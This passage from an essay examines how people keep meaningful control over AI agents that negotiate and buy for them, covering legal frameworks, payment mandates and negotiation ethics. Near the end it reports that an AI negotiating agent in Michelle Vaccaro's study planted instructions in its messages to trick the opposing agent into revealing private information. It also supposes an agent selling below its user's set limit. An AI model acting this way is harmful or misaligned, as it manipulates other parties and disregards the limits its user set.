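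- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing.** It is possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person, among those who designed or used the system, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition includes a final approval. Suppose the seller tells her agent that she is moving on Saturday and has to get rid of the bicycle by then. On Friday the agent sells it for $205, which is above her auto-accept threshold, without asking her. Its behaviour tracked her reasons if it would have held out for more had she told it that the move was off. A seller who approves $160 because her agent never mentioned the better offer makes the final decision, but her wish for more money has had no effect on the result.

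This suggests a practical test: change the participant's reason and see whether the outcome changes. Project Deal came close to running it. One employee asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so in listing after listing. But instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices. Anthropic doesn't think this was because the agents were bad at following instructions. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect, but it shows how a participant who sees her agent following instructions closely could still misjudge her influence on the outcome.

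Tracing can fail because the necessary understanding is split between people. The company that built the agent may know that it sometimes ignores limits, while only the seller knows about the bicycle and is unaware of the agent's weaknesses. If neither understands how those weaknesses could lead to a bad sale of this bicycle, it may be that nobody meets the condition, even though the seller approved the sale.

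In that case she has only *nominal authority*, meaning that she has the right to decide but not the information or alternatives she would need to decide differently. She may then become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), calls a *moral crumple zone*, a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. This protects the technology and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

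Nominal authority concerns the power a person had beforehand, and the crumple zone concerns the blame she gets afterwards. She can have nominal authority without getting the blame, for instance if the law lets her cancel the deal at no cost. But a consent step can easily lead to blame, because it records that she tapped "approve", and a company whose agent misdescribed the offer can point to that record.

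### Asking while the choice is still open

Tomašev and colleagues propose several changes to when and how an agent involves its user, including stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as sending an email outside the organisation, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it. By this standard, an agent needs more supervision when it sends an offer than when it writes one, which fits the legal position that an offer can bind the person on whose behalf it is made.

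They also borrow the term *zone of indifference* from research on organisations, where it means the range of orders a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. Today's agents have a wide zone because they comply with almost any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule. The proposed remedy is "dynamic cognitive friction", the ability to notice that a permitted request is unclear and to question it or ask a person to verify it. If the seller writes, "Just get rid of it by Friday," an agent without this friction might sell the bicycle for $20, while one with it would ask whether her minimum of $150 still applies.

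In highly uncertain situations, Tomašev and colleagues prefer questions asked as the need arises over checkpoints fixed in advance. This is especially promising for the agenda problem. If her agent asks about trains when it first sees two good resorts on a railway line, Claudia can influence which holidays reach the final list, which she couldn't do from an approval screen at the end.

Research on aviation and medicine has found that a steep *authority gradient*, a large gap in rank or expertise, can keep juniors from objecting to a senior person's mistake. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents may likewise be too deferential to challenge an instruction, yet they recommend steeper gradients for irreversible tasks. An agent that defers most when a mistake would be permanent is a poor safeguard. It would be better to strictly limit what the agent may do in such tasks while encouraging it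 to object.

### Who answers for a bad deal

A United Nations convention of 2005 recognised contracts between automated systems that no person had reviewed, and nearly every US state has a similar rule based on a uniform law from 1999. Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that the policy and legal frameworks for AI models transacting on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet" is therefore too strong for contracts. The main unsettled questions are what an agent owes its participant and who pays when it fails.

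The Model Law attributes the agent's action to the seller but does not deal with her relationship to the company that supplied the agent. UNCITRAL notes that any claim she has against that company is unaffected. If her agent sells the bicycle for $140, $10 below her limit, she may have to hand it over and then pursue the company for the $10, which few people would bother to do. The Model Law also doesn't require the software to let her set a limit, see a deal or stop it. Its only way of undoing a deal is the narrow exception for unexpected actions.

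Consumers may get more help from the European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts model rules for lawmakers. According to *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025), the institute's members adopted rules for AI assistants in consumer transactions on 15 April 2025, though these are not law either. The institute's earlier interim report, *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)*, included principles on attributing an assistant's actions and applying consumer law to the contracts it makes.

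Applying consumer law would give buyers more protection. A European consumer who buys from a business online must be able to see the main terms and the total price beforehand, and can usually withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason. If Claudia's agent bought her the wrong suitcase, she could send it back. But the right of withdrawal doesn't cover a hotel room booked for particular dates or a bicycle bought from a private seller. Where it does apply, it protects her better than many consent screens do, because she can use it after discovering the mistake.

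The European Law Institute is working with UNCITRAL on standard contract terms for automated deals, in a project that runs until March 2027 (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*). *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft for companies, dated 28 May 2026, which the institute had not yet approved as its position.

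Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is much more specific about oversight. It requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it
- remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

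The Act's rules for most high-risk uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments provisionally agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027.

The article's scope limits it more than the delay does. The high-risk list includes systems for hiring workers, managing them and judging creditworthiness, but not ordinary shopping or holiday planning. An employer's agent that decides what salary to offer might fall under the article. Even then, the powers, including the stop button, belong to the person the employer assigns to oversee the agent, not to the job applicant.

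Payment systems instead record what the user has authorised. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol with more than 60 other organisations. It relies on *mandates*, digitally signed statements that a shop or bank can verify. When the user is present, she sees the exact items and price and signs for them. If she will be away, she signs an instruction beforehand that can set terms such as the product, a price ceiling and an expiry date, and the agent may buy only within those terms. She can stop a purchase by declining to sign or by setting terms that it doesn't meet. Getting her money back still depends on the shop and the ordinary rules for card payments.

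A signed mandate with a $100 limit firmly protects the user against an agent that spends $120, but not against one that overpays within the limit, since her signature covers that purchase too. The mandate also proves what she signed, but not that she understood it. In a dispute about a badly worded instruction, her signature could be the main evidence against her.

### What the agent owes the other side

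An agent that serves its participant well can still treat the other side badly. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had asked law firms how lawyers advance a client's interests while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. In *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish account of the report, Colliander (2026) writes that the company has explored having the user sign a document confirming the agent's assignment and the rules it must follow, and compares this to a power of attorney. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese account, Anthropic is also studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other, including how often an agent should consult its user and how suspicious it should be of other agents. The reports rest on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

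Lawyers are a useful model because their rules separate bluffing from lying. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid a lawyer to make a false statement of material fact to the other side. But according to the official commentary, negotiators don't ordinarily take a remark about an acceptable price as a statement of fact. By that standard, the bicycle seller's agent could say that she won't go below $170 when her limit is $150, but it couldn't invent a rival buyer who has offered $180. An agent should refuse an instruction to tell that kind of lie, so a participant's control over her agent must have limits.

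Fairness is harder to judge than honesty. Colliander reports that in Project Swap, which had 201 participants, Anthropic told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to make sure everyone else got a book they liked too. The ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while switching from the company's cheapest model to a stronger one had six times that effect. Some of the cooperative agents knowingly took books their own participants had ranked lower so that everyone would get a book.

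Most people would probably approve of giving up a favourite novel so that a colleague gets something to read, but they might not approve of giving up part of a pay rise so that the employer's agent also does well. In both cases, before the participant saw any deal, whoever wrote the agent's instructions had decided how much the other side should count. This is another way of setting the agenda, and it can be hidden. Participants should be able to see how much weight their agent gives the other side and, within the bounds of honesty, to change it.

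The case for ruthless agents is weak. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, over matters such as job contracts and leases, and Colliander reports that warm, empathetic agents consistently outperformed cold, ruthless ones. Ruthless agents had a slight advantage in Project Swap, but the tasks differed, and neither result suggests that a participant loses much by asking for a considerate agent. Vaccaro's agents also devised their own tactics. One planted instructions in its messages to try to trick the other side's agent into revealing private information.

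Human professionals must meet standards before they may represent anyone. An American stockbroker must seek the best available price for a client, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers think AI agents may need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. The test would be more valuable to Claudia, because a certificate would show that the agent bargains competently, but she would still need to know whether it had learned that she loves trains.
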